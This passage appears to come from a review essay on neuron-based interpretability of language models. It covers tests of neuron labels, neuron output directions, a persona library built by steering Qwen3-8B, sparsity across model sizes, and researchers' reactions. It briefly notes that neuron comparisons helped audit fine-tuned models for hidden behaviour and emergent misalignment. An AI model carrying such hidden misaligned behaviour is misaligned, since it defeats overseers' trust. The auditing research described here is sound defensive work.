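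A label that was much too broad would do badly on this test, because the simulated neuron would fire in the wrong places. The test also measures damage to the model's predictions, whereas OpenAI's 2023 scores mostly measured correlation with the real activations. But the test replaces only one neuron at a time, and errors that are harmless in one neuron could add up if researchers replaced thousands of neurons together.

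In the third test, a model used the label to write text that would make the neuron fire. The text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is good evidence that the label names a real cause of firing. The test serves much the same purpose as feature visualization does for images, and it has the same limitation, since it doesn't show whether the neuron also fires for causes the label omits.

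### What a neuron writes

Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. The inputs that make a neuron fire may vary a great deal, but the neuron can write only along one direction, its column of W_2, forwards or backwards.

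One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes "John" more likely. It does so through its negative pole, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron looks thoroughly polysemantic from its inputs alone, and an existing automatic label, based on when it fires, doesn't indicate what the two prompts have in common.

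Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron, for example, counts as clean here even though it fires on unrelated subjects, and a person who used it to detect discussions of passwords would also get many about Bible study. The finding supports labeling neurons by what they do, but it doesn't show how well anyone can label what makes them fire.

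They also answered two other standard objections to neurons. The first is that a direction might mean different things in different layers, which would make neurons in separate layers hard to compare. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second is that facts are spread over many neurons. This turned out to be true, since making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons at once, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

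*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study, tested whether the neurons are useful for detecting harmful text and for steering. A Claude agent or a simple search picked neurons by their top examples, their automatic labels and what they write. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. DeepMind had similar results with learned features. In steering, the neurons did about as well as trained methods, which is better than Gemma Scope's features did in AxBench.

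Neurons also helped to find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment. An auditor can compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model, without choosing between a fixed dictionary and a retrained one.

The *Neuron Persona Library* tests how each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B affects the model's answer to the question "Who are you?" The model was asked twice for each neuron, first with the neuron's activation raised and then with it lowered. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when the activation of neuron 271 in layer 7 was raised.

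To push a neuron, they added its output direction to the residual stream, scaled at first to 1.25 times the stream's typical length. If the reply was incoherent, they tried again at up to three lower strengths. This brought the total to 1.9 million replies, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all of them without human checks. When they reran 580 clear personas with the prompts batched differently, 536 came out the same each time.

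The library covers every neuron in the model, which few labelling projects have done, but each label describes the model's response to one prompt when the neuron is pushed very hard. The smallpox neuron might do something ordinary at its natural strength. The labels are best used as leads to check with top examples and ablation.

### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire's figures for sparsity came from a single model, but inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

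The share of neurons falls as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it drops from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises about twentyfold. The same happens in the other families of dense models, which are those without experts:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
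| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The test on 23 models gives a count of 286,000 neurons for one token, while 200 neurons settle whether a verb is singular or plural, because the two tests have different requirements. The grammar test needs only the difference between two words, and it leaves all the other neurons at their average activations. The test on 23 models sets the other neurons to zero and requires good predictions of every kind of next word. A researcher with one narrow question may therefore need to read only a few hundred neurons, but accounting for everything the model does on a token means reading far more neurons in a large model than in a small one.

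These counts are relevant to how much work it takes to understand a model, but they don't show that the neurons are polysemantic. A larger model could use more neurons simply because it takes more factors into account, even if each neuron still has only one function. The group has announced a labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

It also gave a reason to doubt that neurons in experts are as selective as they look. A neuron in an expert looks selective if its strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. But the router may already have sent similar tokens to that expert, in which case almost any neuron there would look selective. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This may not apply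 to the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

Another reply concerns the text that researchers use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people originally wanted interpretability to anticipate what models will do in unfamiliar situations, where labels that work on ordinary text may fail. The post suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, odd tokens that make models malfunction, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone would.

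This worry has a precedent in BERT, whose neurons seemed to change meaning from one collection of text to the next. Sorting firings by circuit should reduce the problem somewhat, because the connections are part of the model and don't change with the text. But researchers can sort only the firings that their text produces.

### How much of a model do researchers understand?

The essay attracted a lot of attention, which some experienced researchers thought was more than it deserved. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and collected several of their reactions. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes these reactions. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture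 of the field.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because they measure different things. A person can know that one pole responds to Colorado without knowing how the model combines it with thousands of others to plan a trip or write a program. Neither figure has an agreed definition, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much the two researchers disagree. A more objective test would be to replace all the neurons' activations with predictions from their labels and see how much of the model's ability remains. Bricken's team proposed this for learned features in 2023, and Goodfire's simulation does it for single neurons.

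Christopher Potts, who had criticized both autoencoders and the rush to abandon them, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it did not make the underlying problems any easier. Goodfire's measurements, published later, in November, are fairly good evidence for the essay's view, at least for one model, but researchers still have to work out how the labelled neurons combine.

Neel Nanda found the work interesting but said it did not greatly change the picture of interpretability. He also thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). His team adopted measurable progress as its standard in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. By that standard, the companion study's results on steering and auditing are a better argument for neurons than any percentage of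 readable poles.

Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken his claims too far and that the work was not a full solution. He said it was still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If the model often uses a combination as a unit, with a meaning that none of its neurons has alone, labelling every neuron would miss that meaning.

The curve neurons show this on a small scale. In 2024 Gorton's sparse autoencoders found features, spread over several neurons, for curves at angles that none of the ten neurons covers. Cammarata has reported that autoencoder features respond more broadly than the neurons do, and Leiphone concludes that the tool may be creating the features it seems to untangle. Gorton's features did respond to particular angles, so they were not arbitrary. But two neighbouring curve neurons firing weakly together would also indicate an angle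 in between, and an autoencoder could turn that into a feature even if the network never used it as one. Testing this would require ablating the combination and checking whether that impairs later neurons, such as the circle detectors, more than changing the same neurons separately does.
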